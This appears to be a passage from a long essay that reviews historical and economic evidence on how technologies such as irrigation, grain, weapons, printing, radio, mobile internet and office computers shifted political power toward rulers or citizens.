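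They then compared 160 countries on a democracy scale from −10 to +10, averaged over 1991 to 2010. Before any adjustments, a country with a share of 1 scored 9.7 points lower than one with a share of 0. Most of their adjusted estimates are around 7 points, and the journal version, *Irrigation And Autocracy*, gives about 6. They illustrate the 7-point estimate with Algeria, which has a share of 0.79, and Turkey, which has 0.08. Multiplying the difference of 0.71 by 7 gives about 5 points, the whole gap between the two countries' scores in 2010. Turkey has become much less democratic since then, though its rainfall has hardly changed.

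The weakest point is the long gap between ancient irrigation and modern government. Bentzen and colleagues think that irrigation created powerful elites who later resisted democracy, but dry countries have other things in common that could also explain the result. When they adjust for all their main geographical variables at once, the estimate is 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 13.4, so its direction is more certain than its size.

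The elites were often landlords rather than kings. A geographer in Persia in the 1920s described wealthy families who bought desert, paid for a water system and attracted hundreds of tenants, whom they could easily reduce to near slavery. In their 2017 article, Bentzen and colleagues also show that dependence on irrigation predicts unequal landholding. Irrigation could concentrate private power even where the state was weak.

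But farmers can share canals without a despot or a landlord. Elinor Ostrom's cases of farmer-run irrigation, such as the Valencian canals, disprove any strict version of Wittfogel's thesis. Bentzen and colleagues reply that such arrangements tend not to last as long as centralised ones, because a ruler can seize a whole system by guarding the point where water enters it. Valencia is an exception. Its farmers ran their own water under absolute monarchs and under Franco's dictatorship, but this gave them no say in who governed Spain.

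### Grain

Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that the rise of the first states depended on whether tax collectors could take farmers' food. The traditional explanation is that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and the surplus fed kings, soldiers and priests.

Grain ripens all at once and keeps for months. Cassava, a starchy root, can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it, but it rots soon after harvest. A village that eats 365 tonnes of grain a year has nearly all of it in storage just after the harvest, while one that eats the same amount of cassava needs only about a tonne out of the ground on any given day. A tax collector could dig up the rest, but it would spoil on the way to the capital.

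Mayshar and colleagues' main test uses the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies that grades political hierarchy on five levels, from independent villages to large states. A powerful ruler might force people to grow grain, so the researchers measured grain's effect using how many more calories it could yield than roots and tubers in the local climate. They estimate that growing mainly grain raised a society by just over one level, for example from a large chiefdom to a state. After accounting for grain growing, they found no clear effect of more productive land on hierarchy.

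The Atlas's main weakness here is that most of it describes societies in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, thousands of years after the first states. Mayshar and colleagues therefore also looked at the period after 1492, when crops crossed the Atlantic in both directions. Hierarchy increased where the new crops gave grain a greater advantage over tubers, but not where they only made the land more productive. The evidence that grain increased hierarchy through taxation is much more limited, because only 56 societies had usable tax data.

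In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) placed 868 cultures on a family tree of languages and estimated the order in which farming, taxes and states appeared. Grain most likely came before states, whereas intensive farming, which includes irrigation, was as likely to result from states as to cause them. The researchers caution that the method rests on strong assumptions and that some of their samples are small.

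Other researchers doubt that the crop determined where states emerged. *The Origins of States* summarises work by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who find that states emerged mostly where land was rich and people had nowhere good to go. Both explanations could be partly right, since a farmer who can neither hide his harvest nor leave has very little bargaining power.

Tubers look rather like a decentralising design. Farmers could plant them without a ruler's permission, and Mayshar and colleagues find that complex hierarchies rarely arose where productive roots and tubers were available. This fits the idea that farmers preferred food a tax collector could not carry away.

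### What a ruler can see

Stasavage (2020), in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, argues that whether a ruler had to consult anyone depended partly on how well the ruler could see what people produced. Neither grain nor canals determine whether rulers have to consult. The political scientist James Scott uses the term "legibility" for how well a state can observe the society it governs.

Suppose a ruler expects a harvest of 100 tonnes from every village and demands 20 in tax. On a uniform plain, where harvests range from 95 to 105 tonnes, every village pays between 19% and 21% of its harvest. In broken hill country, where they range from 50 to 150, the same demand takes 40% of the worst harvest and 13% of the best. Some villages will revolt or leave, and others will pay far less than they could. The villagers know what they grew, so the ruler does better if he gives them a council where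 they can bargain over the tax. If he sent officials to measure the fields, he would need the council less.

Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, tested this on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, 186 societies that anthropologists chose to represent the world's cultures. They measured how much potential crop yields varied within a small area around each society. Their main comparison covers 158 societies, about 60% of which had a council at village or central level. The coefficient in their *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix* implies that a society with ten times as much local variation was about 15 percentage points more likely to have a council.

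The result is fragile. When Ahmed and Stasavage compare only societies with the same principal crop, the estimate falls by about a fifth and loses statistical significance, partly because the sample shrinks to 128. The measure also counts any council, including one that a few elders controlled.

Stasavage also found that among societies without bureaucrats, those with councils had clearly more variable land, but among societies with bureaucrats there was almost no difference. This supports the theory, because the difference should shrink if officials can supply the information that a council otherwise provided. He adds that the order matters, because people already used to meeting in an assembly may be able to control the officials who come later.

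Bureaucracies could collect more tax. Diplomacy and Commerce, reviewing Stasavage's book, puts tax revenue at about 10% of output in Song China and 7% under the Abbasid caliphs, but barely 1% in medieval Europe. Stasavage argues that Europe had assemblies in large part because its states were weak.

Writing helped officials keep track of all this. Opie and Atkinson find that it was more likely to emerge in societies that already raised taxes. In *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, they say that small elites then used it to build laws and institutions that maintained extreme hierarchies. But those elites often decided whether to adopt writing, so its presence in their states is weak evidence of what the script itself did. The Incas kept the records of an empire on knotted cords instead of in a script, and Athenians carved laws on stone for citizens to read.

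Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026), in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, found that past rulers tended to be more autocratic when they had revenue they could control without the population's help, such as mines, royal estates, trade routes and war booty. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if being easy to tax always led to autocracy, because rulers who lived on taxes should then have been the most autocratic. The researchers scored 40 cases from 31 past political units on how concentrated power was and how far ordinary people could take part, using signs such as whether there was a palace more than five times the size of an average house. Revenue that rulers controlled independently was among the strongest predictors of autocracy. It accounts for 54% of the variation, compared with 11% for population size. The time since farming began had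 no significant relationship with autocracy.

Specialists chose and scored cases they knew, which could have influenced the results. A ruler who is already strong can also seize a mine, so the correlation does not show which came first. But the correlation helps reconcile the other findings. Taxable grain could support a state. If the state depended on farmers who could hide part of the crop or move away, its ruler often had to share power with them, and he had less reason to if he owned a silver mine. Kulveit and colleagues' comparison of automated economies with oil states relies on the same mechanism.

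Feinman and colleagues also found large changes within single societies. Rome's score changed over time, and the emperors replaced elected officials with aristocrats loyal to themselves. Romans grew wheat both before and after the Republic fell, so the technology of food production cannot explain that change.

### Cheap weapons and large armies

Iron is an early test of Orwell's rule that cheap weapons favour ordinary people. Iron ore is much more common than the tin used in bronze, so iron eventually let many more men carry good weapons. If the rule always holds, power should have spread.

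Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, and his colleagues tested 17 possible causes of the growth of large, complex societies over the past 10,000 years. The explanation that best fitted their historical database combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. Iron weapons were cheap and cavalry was expensive, but both went with larger states. Mounted raiders could strike farming communities quickly, which gave them a reason to unite under one command.

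Turchin and colleagues measured the size and complexity of societies, not whether their rulers answered to anyone, which is the main limitation for this question. The dates when societies adopted particular weapons are also often uncertain. Because population explains so little of the variation in autocracy among Feinman and colleagues' cases, the growth of large states after iron spread is only weak evidence that iron made government more autocratic. That growth is, however, evidence against the idea that cheap weapons keep political units small.

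**Gunpowder.** Kings who could afford expensive early siege cannon could knock down the walls of rebellious nobles. Engineers then designed low, thick fortifications that resisted cannon fire, but these were also very expensive. Muskets were relatively cheap, but a musket was of little use in battle without hundreds of others firing beside it. Large armies had an advantage over small ones, and only a state with a steady income could feed and drill them. In the seventeenth century the Dutch Republic, governed by provincial assemblies, fought with much the same weapons as Louis XIV. Orwell credited the musket with making the French Revolution possible, but ten years after the Revolution began, an army with muskets helped Napoleon take power.

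The number of soldiers a ruler needs may matter more than the price of their weapons. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the Polish-British sociologist Stanislav Andreski called the share of a population that serves in war the *military participation ratio*. In a country of 10 million people, the ratio is 0.2% if the army consists of 20,000 armoured horsemen and 5% if it consists of 500,000 infantrymen. Andreski argued that a higher ratio tends to reduce inequality, because rulers have to satisfy the people they arm.

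Stasavage's data fit this idea. Councils were about twice as common in societies that gave warriors great prestige as in societies that gave them no particular prestige. He suggests that the prestige and the councils were both part of the same bargain between rulers and warriors, and does not think that the prestige caused the councils.

Industry later made very high military participation possible. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and Stasavage, compares the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. It finds that railways significantly increased the size of armies because they could carry and supply far more soldiers. In the late twentieth century, weapons that struck accurately from a distance made mass armies less desirable. The French Revolution made little difference to the overall level of mobilisation, though historians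 often treat it as the turning point.

A sample of great powers leaves out the weaker states that lost wars or never fought large ones. Railways also spread alongside factories, population growth and nationalism, which makes the effect of railways alone hard to measure. Some of the figures are rough because Onorato and colleagues had to fill in missing population numbers, and they warn that their source may exaggerate the size of China's forces.

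In nineteenth-century Europe, some reformers linked military service to voting with the demand "one man, one gun, one vote". Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that elites who needed willing conscripts began to provide public services and take less for themselves. But Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), which reproduces their abstract, also mentions policies to make the population more uniform. A government that builds schools so that peasants will fight for it gives them a valuable service but also decides what they learn.

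Conscription often came without political rights. *Drafting the Great Army* describes how Napoleon drafted tens of thousands of civilians every year, though many of them evaded service. Russia made all men liable for service in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. Hundreds of thousands of Black Americans served in the First World War, and most of those who returned to the South still could not vote. Britain, by contrast, gave many working men the vote in 1867 and 1884, while its army was still all-volunteer.

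Mass armies gave ordinary men bargaining power because they could refuse to fight, but rulers could respond with concessions, propaganda or military police. Mass military service therefore seems to have made wider political rights more likely without guaranteeing them. Better weapons also eventually replaced the technology that created this bargaining power.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, during a century of civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Gunners helped the warlord Oda Nobunaga win the battle of Nagashino in 1575. Yet when American warships arrived in 1853, Japan had fallen far behind in military technology.

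Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese had deliberately given up guns. The samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman, and the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, placed gunmaking under official control and ordered fewer guns. Perrin, who had nuclear arms in mind, took this as proof that a society can abandon an effective weapon.

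Historians of Japan dispute both the extent of the change and the reason for it. The country was at peace for most of the next two centuries, so lords had little reason to buy new guns, whether or not they preferred swords. They still kept guns in their armouries. The historian David Howell has shown that guns also remained common in villages, where farmers used them to drive off wild boar and deer. The government regulated these guns and treated many of them as farm tools.

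The surviving part of Perrin's case is good evidence that integration matters, because the same gun could be a battlefield weapon or a farm tool depending on who held it and under what rules. But control over weapons helped an autocratic government stay in power. The shoguns could let their guns grow old because no foreign army was threatening to invade. After 1853 Japan bought and built modern weapons quickly, as one would expect if the competition view is right.

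### The states that survived

These cases show that a technology can serve different political systems and still favour one of them. This is clearest for crops and water, where grain that officials could count and canals that landowners could block seem to have made hierarchy more likely on average. But farmers also shared irrigation works without a despot, and grain fed both republics and empires. The price of weapons alone does not consistently favour liberty or autocracy. Whether the ruler needed many willing people to use them mattered more.

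Centralised societies may have survived more often than others, which could make technologies look more centralising than they were. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022) notes that most of humanity may not have lived under centralised government until the seventeenth century, and that Eurasian states later conquered or exterminated many peoples without centralised government. Suppose 100 societies adopt a new technology, and half of them centralise while half share power. If 80% of the centralised societies survive their neighbours' attacks but only 40% of the others do, a historian will later find 40 centralised societies and 20 others. Two thirds of the survivors are centralised, although the technology did not push any society either way.

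The size of this bias differs between the studies. Bentzen and colleagues compare modern countries, all of which are states that survived or successors to them. *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood*, by Jacob Hariri, suggests that Europe's empires added another distortion, because early states outside Europe were better able to resist colonisation and the institutions that came with it. The irrigation result holds both among former colonies and among countries Europeans never colonised, but it is smaller among the former colonies. The *Ethnographic Atlas* includes stateless peoples, but mostly those remote enough to have survived until anthropologists arrived. If states had already absorbed the stateless farmers on good grain land, the link between grain and hierarchy would look stronger than it was.

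Mayshar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also using archaeological sites, since a settlement can leave traces even if its people were conquered. They found that after farming began, signs of complex societies increased only where farming had probably started with grain. Stone temples last better than wooden meeting houses, so hierarchies are overrepresented in this record too. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that later conquest explains the whole connection between grain and hierarchy.

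Whether selection counts as a bias depends on the question. Researchers should try to remove the effect of conquest if they are studying how a crop changes the society that plants it, but include it if they want to know who will hold power several centuries later. A village that escaped taxation by growing cassava could still lose its land to an army that lived on grain.

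## Evidence from printing, radio and the internet

If the integration argument is right, a tool's political effect should change soon after someone new takes control of it. Crops and canals are poor tests of this, because the societies that used them changed over centuries and in many ways at once. Communication technologies are better tests, because a new government can take over a radio station in an afternoon while the transmitters and listeners stay the same.

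### Printing

Johann Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500, 60 of the 100 largest European cities had a press. The Catholic Church, one of the first big customers, ordered devotional books, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, the certificates that promised to reduce a sinner's punishment. Martin Luther then used the same kind of press to attack indulgences. The 30 publications he wrote between 1517 and 1520 sold more than 300,000 copies.

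Presses may have gone to cities that would have turned Protestant anyway, perhaps because more people there could read. In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2014) tried to separate this possibility from the effect of the press itself. Printers spread outwards from Mainz, so he used each city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it had a press, and compared cities on that basis. He estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. In a 2012 draft, he put the effect at 52 points in 1530 and 44 in 1560, so it faded as other things, including politics, became more important.

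This method goes wrong if cities near Mainz were more open to Luther for some other reason. For example, many of them lay in the Holy Roman Empire, where the emperor was too weak to silence every preacher. Rubin adjusts for other differences between cities, but he can't completely rule out such a reason. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, also question how far Germany, where Luther's supporters dominated the presses, should shape ideas about print elsewhere. In England, the Crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, a near-monopoly on printing in 1557, and the guild hunted down unlicensed presses.

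Even in Germany it is unclear whether power spread. The Pope lost some power, but city councils themselves often brought in the Protestant preachers, and some councillors hoped to confiscate Church property. Protestant princes ended up running the churches as well as the courts in their lands.

Chinese printers had used carved wooden blocks for centuries before Gutenberg. A woodblock workshop needed carvers, wood, ink and paper, but no metal type, so it was cheap to start and fairly easy to hide. The state made heavy use of woodblock printing, although by Orwell's reasoning about weapons it should have been the more democratic kind. Officials printed a standard edition of the Confucian classics in the tenth century, and the Song dynasty (960–1279) went on to print law codes and medical books. Candidates studied the classics for the examinations that selected the emperor's officials, so cheaper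 books helped emperors recruit educated men from outside the great families. The Song government also banned private printing of calendars and of writings on border defence, though commercial printers often ignored the bans. The Chinese case shows that an empire could make good use of print, but without a comparison like Rubin's it can't show how much print strengthened the empire.

The Ottoman Empire is the usual example of a state that kept print out. Two sultans are said to have banned printing in the languages of Islam on pain of death, in 1485 and 1515, but Ayalon notes in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that nobody has found a copy of either decree. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story to a rumour that began in early modern Europe and that Ottoman writers adopted in the nineteenth century. Jewish exiles from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul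 by the mid-1490s, and Armenian and Greek presses followed.

In 1727 Sultan Ahmet III explicitly allowed printing in Arabic script. Over the rest of the century, Istanbul's printers produced 24 books in that script, with a total of about 13,000 copies. Europe's printers had produced between 15 and 20 million copies in their first fifty years, by Ayalon's figures. Rubin's draft gives nearly eight million, which is still several hundred times Istanbul's total. So official permission did not start a printing boom. Demand for printed books may have been low, but that is partly a guess, because people at the time wrote very little about why they did not print.

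### German radio before and after Hitler

German radio was fairly dispersed at first. In 1923 and 1924 the state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters, which chose their own programmes. Within months a single agency was producing all the political news, and the government soon took a majority stake in it. A 1926 regulation then banned political content.

The government changed course in 1929, when it used the radio to campaign against nationalists, including the Nazis, who had organised a referendum against paying reparations for the First World War. Political news favoured the government from then on, and Nazi politicians appeared on air only four times before 1933. In the second half of 1932 the Interior Ministry took over management of the regional companies. Hitler inherited this system when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. He had never spoken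 on the radio before, but spoke 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these changes to measure radio's effect. They calculated the signal strength in each of more than 900 districts from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between, then checked whether the Nazi vote grew faster or slower where the signal was strong. They used signal strength rather than simply comparing radio owners with non-owners because those two groups differed in other ways.

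Broadcasters had put the transmitters where they would reach the most people, so districts with a strong signal were more urban. Adena and colleagues adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large city, occupations, religion and how each district had voted in 1924, before most Germans could listen. They found that signal strength had no significant effect on the Nazi vote in the 1928 election, when radio was still apolitical, as one would expect if the adjustments had worked.

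By September 1930 the broadcasts favoured the government. Each extra percentage point of households with a radio subscription, as predicted from the signal, cut the growth of the Nazi vote by 0.217 points. The average district had a predicted rate of 18.76%, so the total effect was

0.217 × 18.76 ≈ 4.1 points.

Without radio, the Nazis would have won about 22.3% of the vote instead of 18.2%. In March 1933, with Hitler in control, the effect had the opposite sign:

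0.128 × 22.83 ≈ 2.9 points.

This time the Nazis would have won about 41.0% without radio, instead of 43.9%. The second estimate measures the change since the previous November, when the broadcasts still opposed Hitler, so part of it may come from those broadcasts ending rather than from the new ones persuading people.

New transmitters cannot explain the reversal, because the estimated effect of radio still changed sign when Adena and colleagues used a single year's signal map for both elections. Nazi violence and the arrest of Communist leaders certainly affected the March election, but they could have produced this pattern only if they helped the Nazis more in districts with good reception. The reversal is therefore strong evidence that radio's effect on support for democracy depended on who chose the programmes.

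The study is weaker evidence that radio was neutral in its effect on power, because in both elections radio helped whoever already controlled it. The Weimar government kept the Nazis and Communists off the air in 1930, and the Nazis shut out every party except their coalition partner in 1933. The study covers only radio systems controlled by the government. Its results are what one would expect if broadcasting tends to strengthen whoever controls the transmitters, a pattern known in the integration argument as reinforcement.

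The reversal also doesn't show that radio brought Hitler to power. His party rose from 2.6% of the vote in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 while the broadcasts mostly opposed it, and he gained control of radio only after he became chancellor.

Radio seems to have worked better for the democrats than for the Nazis. Assuming four voters listened to each subscribed set, Adena and colleagues estimate that the democrats' 1930 broadcasts persuaded about 37% of persuadable listeners, against 10% for the Nazi broadcasts of 1933. But it is easier to put people off a party than to make them vote for one. The Nazi campaign was also short and aimed at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

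Adena and colleagues conclude that keeping extremists off the air can protect a young democracy. The 1930 result supports them, but the restrictions required a government that could decide who spoke, and by the end of 1932 a single ministry ran the stations. If the nine regional companies had stayed independent, Hitler would have had to take them over one by one. He already commanded the police, so that might have delayed him only by weeks, but the election was five weeks away.

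The Nazi government controlled the radio programmes, but their effect depended on the audience. Later in the 1930s, radio propaganda increased both antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and deportations of Jews, which often followed denunciations by neighbours. On average, an increase of one standard deviation in signal strength raised each by about a fifth. But in towns that had had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century and no pogrom during the Black Death, the same increase cut deportations by 28% and letters by 45%. Adena and colleagues take the absence of a pogrom as a sign of a less antisemitic local tradition, and they think listeners there concluded that the regime was lying to them.

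### Rwandan radio

Radio can also help organise violence. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) urged Hutus to kill members of the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott compares villages with and without RTLM reception and attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the violence, to the broadcasts. More of the additional militia violence came from neighbouring villages than from the villages with reception, which suggests that people who heard the station drew in others who had not.

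The main weakness is that he measured who could listen, not who did. The estimate could be well off if people in well-covered villages rarely tuned in, or if people elsewhere heard the broadcasts in other ways.

RTLM was formally a private company, but its backers were close to the ruling party, and The Journalist's Resource describes it as a key outlet for the Hutu-led government. Private ownership does not stop a station from serving the government if the owners share its aims. A weaker state would not necessarily have made radio harmless either, because a militia with a transmitter could have broadcast the same message.

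### Liberation technology

Unlike radio, mobile phones and the internet let users send messages as well as receive them. In 2010 Diamond called them "liberation technology". The argument is that cheap, decentralised networks let people find news their government wants to hide and arrange protests that nobody could organise openly. The two effects reinforce each other, since protesting is safer when others join in, and phones help people find out whether others will.

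The writer Evgeny Morozov attacked this optimism in *The Net Delusion* (2011). He argued that governments could use the same networks for propaganda and surveillance, often more cheaply than before. After the Iranian protests of 2009, for instance, the authorities put photographs of protesters online and asked the public to identify them. Morozov also doubted that most people would use the internet for politics when it offered so much entertainment.

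Both sides could find examples, so economists looked for ways to measure the average effect.

**Phones and protest.** Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in a study also called *Liberation Technology*, compared small areas throughout Africa between 1998 and 2012, as basic "2G" phone networks spread. These networks carried calls and texts but very little internet. Phone companies tend to build first in richer or urban areas, where protests may be more or less common regardless of phone coverage. To isolate the effect of phones, the economists used lightning, which damages phone equipment and slowed the spread of coverage in stormy areas. Lightning had no relationship with protests before phones arrived, so storms are unlikely to have affected protests except through phone coverage.

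Mobile phones increased protest, but only in bad economic times. When a country's growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8–23% more in areas with full mobile coverage than in areas with none, depending on which count of protests was used. The effect was larger in non-democracies and where the state had captured the traditional media. Better information and easier coordination each accounted for about half of the effect.

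This counts against the premise that rulers can make any tool serve them. Many of the governments that licensed phone networks were far from democratic, yet the networks made it easier to protest against them. In a later summary, Manacorda and Tesei suggest that governments accepted this risk because phones were good for the economy. A ruler who wants the economic benefits of a technology may have to accept some of its political risks. But protests do not necessarily transfer power, and the study does not measure how many of these protests achieved anything.

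**Mobile internet and trust.** 3G networks let people browse the web and share videos from a phone. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) combined coverage maps with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. In an average region, 39% of the population gained 3G access over the decade, which reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021) compares the fall in approval to the effect of a 2.2-point rise in unemployment.

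3G had no effect on approval where governments censored the internet. Where the internet was free but the government controlled newspapers and television, the effect was larger than average, presumably because people had learned less from other sources. Censoring governments may differ from others in ways the study cannot measure. But 3G brought more people online in both groups of countries, so the difference in its effect most likely comes from what they could read there.

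In the eight least corrupt countries, which include Denmark, Japan and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government. Guriev and colleagues think people there learned that their governments were better than they had thought. They also found that real corruption scandals changed public opinion much more in regions with 3G, which suggests that the internet exposed misconduct as well as spreading discontent.

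Trust in government can fall without power spreading. In European elections, ten years of 3G expansion reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 points. Populists on the right and left gained, while other opposition parties did not. If a populist winner then weakens the courts, the internet will have indirectly helped to concentrate power. Guriev and colleagues also cite research finding that the spread of the Russian social network VK increased both the likelihood of protests and support for the regime.

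The surveys end in 2017, and governments have learned a lot since then. Russia, for example, blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022. The finding that censorship cancels the effect is therefore more useful today than the average effect, which depends on how many governments censored the internet when the surveys were taken.

### A way through the firewall

China blocks many foreign websites with a system called the Great Firewall. People can get around it with software that disguises their traffic, an example of a tool that engineers built to escape central control. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people get such a tool for free.

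They ran the experiment at universities in Beijing from 2015 to 2017. Their 2018 draft reports 1,800 students, while *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, reports roughly 1,400. Some students got free access for 18 months, and others got nothing. They also spent four months encouraging some of the students with access to read foreign news, first with newsletters and then with quizzes that offered small cash prizes.

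Nearly half the students who got only the software never used it, and those who used it spent almost no time on blocked news sites. Students who were also encouraged with small prizes went from reading almost none of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. About 23% of them later paid to keep their access. Fear probably doesn't explain the earlier lack of interest, since a few dollars in prizes would not make a frightened student feel safe. Chen and Yang think students had underestimated what the foreign press could tell them, and Yang says people need to be told where to look (American Economic Association, *Breaching the Great Firewall*, 2019).

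Reading the news made the students more aware of events that the censors had hidden and more pessimistic about the economy. SCCEI reports that their trust in the government was 21.3% lower and that they were 64% more likely to plan to study abroad. But they were no more likely to say they would protest, and a ruler may be glad to see critics leave the country.

News did not spread far either. If a student knew about a censored event from foreign sites, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's simulations, this effect is too weak for news to reach the whole student population, even if many more students got free access. If every student also got the encouragement, enough of them would read foreign news to inform everyone. The simulations assume that the government's behaviour would not change, but a censor would probably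 intervene if a whole university were reading the *New York Times*.

### Control or technology?

| Technology | Who controlled the content | Measured effect | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing in Europe, 1450–1600 | Many printers and their customers | Cities with a press at least 29 points more likely to be Protestant by 1600 | Reformers, and often local rulers |
| German radio, 1930 | Elected government | Nazi vote 4.1 points lower | The government |
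| German radio, March 1933 | Hitler's government | Nazi vote 2.9 points higher | The government |
| Rwandan radio, 1994 | Private company allied with the rulers | About 10% of the violence | Hutu extremists |
| 2G phones in Africa, 1998–2012 | Users | Protests 8–23% higher in downturns | Protesters |
| 3G where the internet was free, 2008–2017 | Users and websites | Lower approval of most governments, higher in the least corrupt countries | Populist parties, in European elections |
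| 3G where the government censored it, 2008–2017 | Government, through filters | No effect on approval | Nobody measurably |
| Firewall software alone, China, 2015–2017 | Users | Almost no foreign news read | Nobody measurably |
| Firewall software with encouragement, China, 2015–2017 | Users | Trust in government 21.3% lower, no more willingness to protest | Readers, but not visibly the opposition |

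Who controlled a technology explains whom it helped better than the type of technology does. German radio is the clearest case, because control of it changed while the medium stayed almost the same. In all three radio cases, radio helped the people who chose the programmes. Where users chose what to read and send, the effects mostly went against those in power, unless the government had unusually little corruption or the users weren't interested.

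The technology still matters. Guriev and colleagues checked whether 2G networks also reduced trust in government, and found that approval, if anything, rose slightly as they spread. Many of the same governments were in charge when 3G arrived, yet 3G had the opposite effect. The obvious difference is that people could now browse the web and watch videos. (This doesn't contradict the African results, since a determined minority can organise a protest by text message while most people's opinions stay the same.)

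Technology also affects who is likely to gain control. A radio set cannot transmit, and two stations using the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so some authority has to decide who may broadcast. Transmitters are also expensive and easy to find. Governments need not choose the programmes themselves, and many democracies have kept broadcasters largely independent of ministers. But taking over radio is much easier for a government than controlling every phone. In the terms used for AI, radio is malleable but probably favours central control.

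The 3G data support the idea that one-to-many media are easier to capture. Every country in the study that censored the internet also censored its press more than most, but many governments that controlled newspapers and television did not censor the internet. Guriev and colleagues attribute this to the internet's decentralised structure, which makes censorship technically difficult. That advantage may shrink if most people come to rely on a few large companies, which a government can pressure.

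Printing shows that the number of independent sources matters more than whether the audience can answer back. Like a radio broadcast, a pamphlet reaches many people who cannot reply through it, but a printer expelled from one German city could set up in the next. Printing was much easier to police in England because a guild held a monopoly on it.

A government also doesn't need complete control of a medium. The Great Firewall has always had holes, partly because foreign businesses need them. Chen and Yang describe how the authorities disrupted some of the cheaper circumvention services during the annual session of the National People's Congress and then left them alone. The holes did the government little harm while few people wanted to use them. People who build tools for evading censorship therefore have to create demand for uncensored information, which is hard to do openly in the countries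 where it would help most.

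## Evidence from computers and machines in workplaces

Radio helped whoever chose the programmes, but the medium also affected who was likely to gain control of it. We can compare these two influences in workplaces, because thousands of organisations with very different chains of command have installed much the same machines.

In 1958 two American management scholars, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, forecast in the *Harvard Business Review* that computers would centralise large companies by the 1980s. They thought companies left decisions to middle managers largely because top managers could not keep track of everything. With computers and mathematical planning, top managers could take those decisions back, and many middle managers would lose status or their jobs. Others came to expect the same, but *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures* (Zannetos and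 Sertel, 1970) found opinions of every kind.

At first, prices favoured centralised computing. According to Grosch's law, a rule of thumb, a computer's power rose with the square of its cost. A company with $4 million could buy four machines at $1 million each, or one machine with four times their combined power. King (1984), in *Centralized vs. decentralized computing*, reports that tests supported this rule, and that until the late 1970s almost all writers on the subject agreed that centralised computing saved money.

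Small, cheap computers then removed much of this advantage, but the arguments inside organisations continued. King concludes that these arguments had mainly been about control, and that people often used cost as a respectable way to argue about it. He thinks computing's effects on an organisation depend more on the intentions of the people who introduce it than on the technology.

### Forty-two cities

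*The interests served by technological reform* (Kraemer and Dutton, 1979) tested who gained from computers in American city governments. In 1976 six investigators studied 42 cities with more than 50,000 people, chosen to vary in how they organised computing and how much they used it. They spent an average of three person-weeks in each city, interviewing officials, reading records and collecting questionnaires. They then judged whether computing had raised, lowered or not changed the influence of each kind of official.

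The study compared five hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Who should gain | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | City managers and other top administrators | Managers gained in about 27% of cities |
| Technocratic | Planners who can analyse the data | Planners gained in about 27% |
| Old-style | Elected mayors and councils | Mayors gained in 19%; councils gained in 5% and lost in 20% |
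| Pluralistic | All these officials together | One official's gains did not go with another's |
| Reinforcement | Whoever already has the most influence | The best fit overall |

Influence shifted in about 80% of the cities, but usually not by much. Few officials used the computers heavily. Each kind of official routinely consulted the data banks on population, housing and the local economy in only about a tenth of cities. Managers made more use of the systems that tracked spending and staff, and in about half the cities they routinely used them to monitor departments.

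Different officials gained in different cities, which counts against the pluralistic hypothesis that they would all gain together. Planners and managers did not tend to gain in the same cities. The hypothesis had looked promising at first because cities where one kind of official used computers a lot were usually cities where the others did too.

The form of government helped explain who gained influence. Computing tended to shift influence to the mayor in cities run by a strong mayor, and to the professional manager in cities where the council hired one to run the city. In larger cities, whose departments already had more independence, influence tended to move from the top manager towards departments and planners. The reinforcement hypothesis predicts these patterns. Kraemer and Dutton also cite a study of Soviet computing by Erik Hoffmann, who expected Communist leaders to use the new systems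 to pursue their old goals.

Reinforcement does not always centralise power, because computers can also help several departments keep power they already share. But the councils' losses show that the overall effect was not neutral. Kraemer and Dutton call computing malleable but not apolitical, and say the cities' systems favoured planners and managers over elected officials. They attribute this largely to earlier reforms that had strengthened professional administrators.

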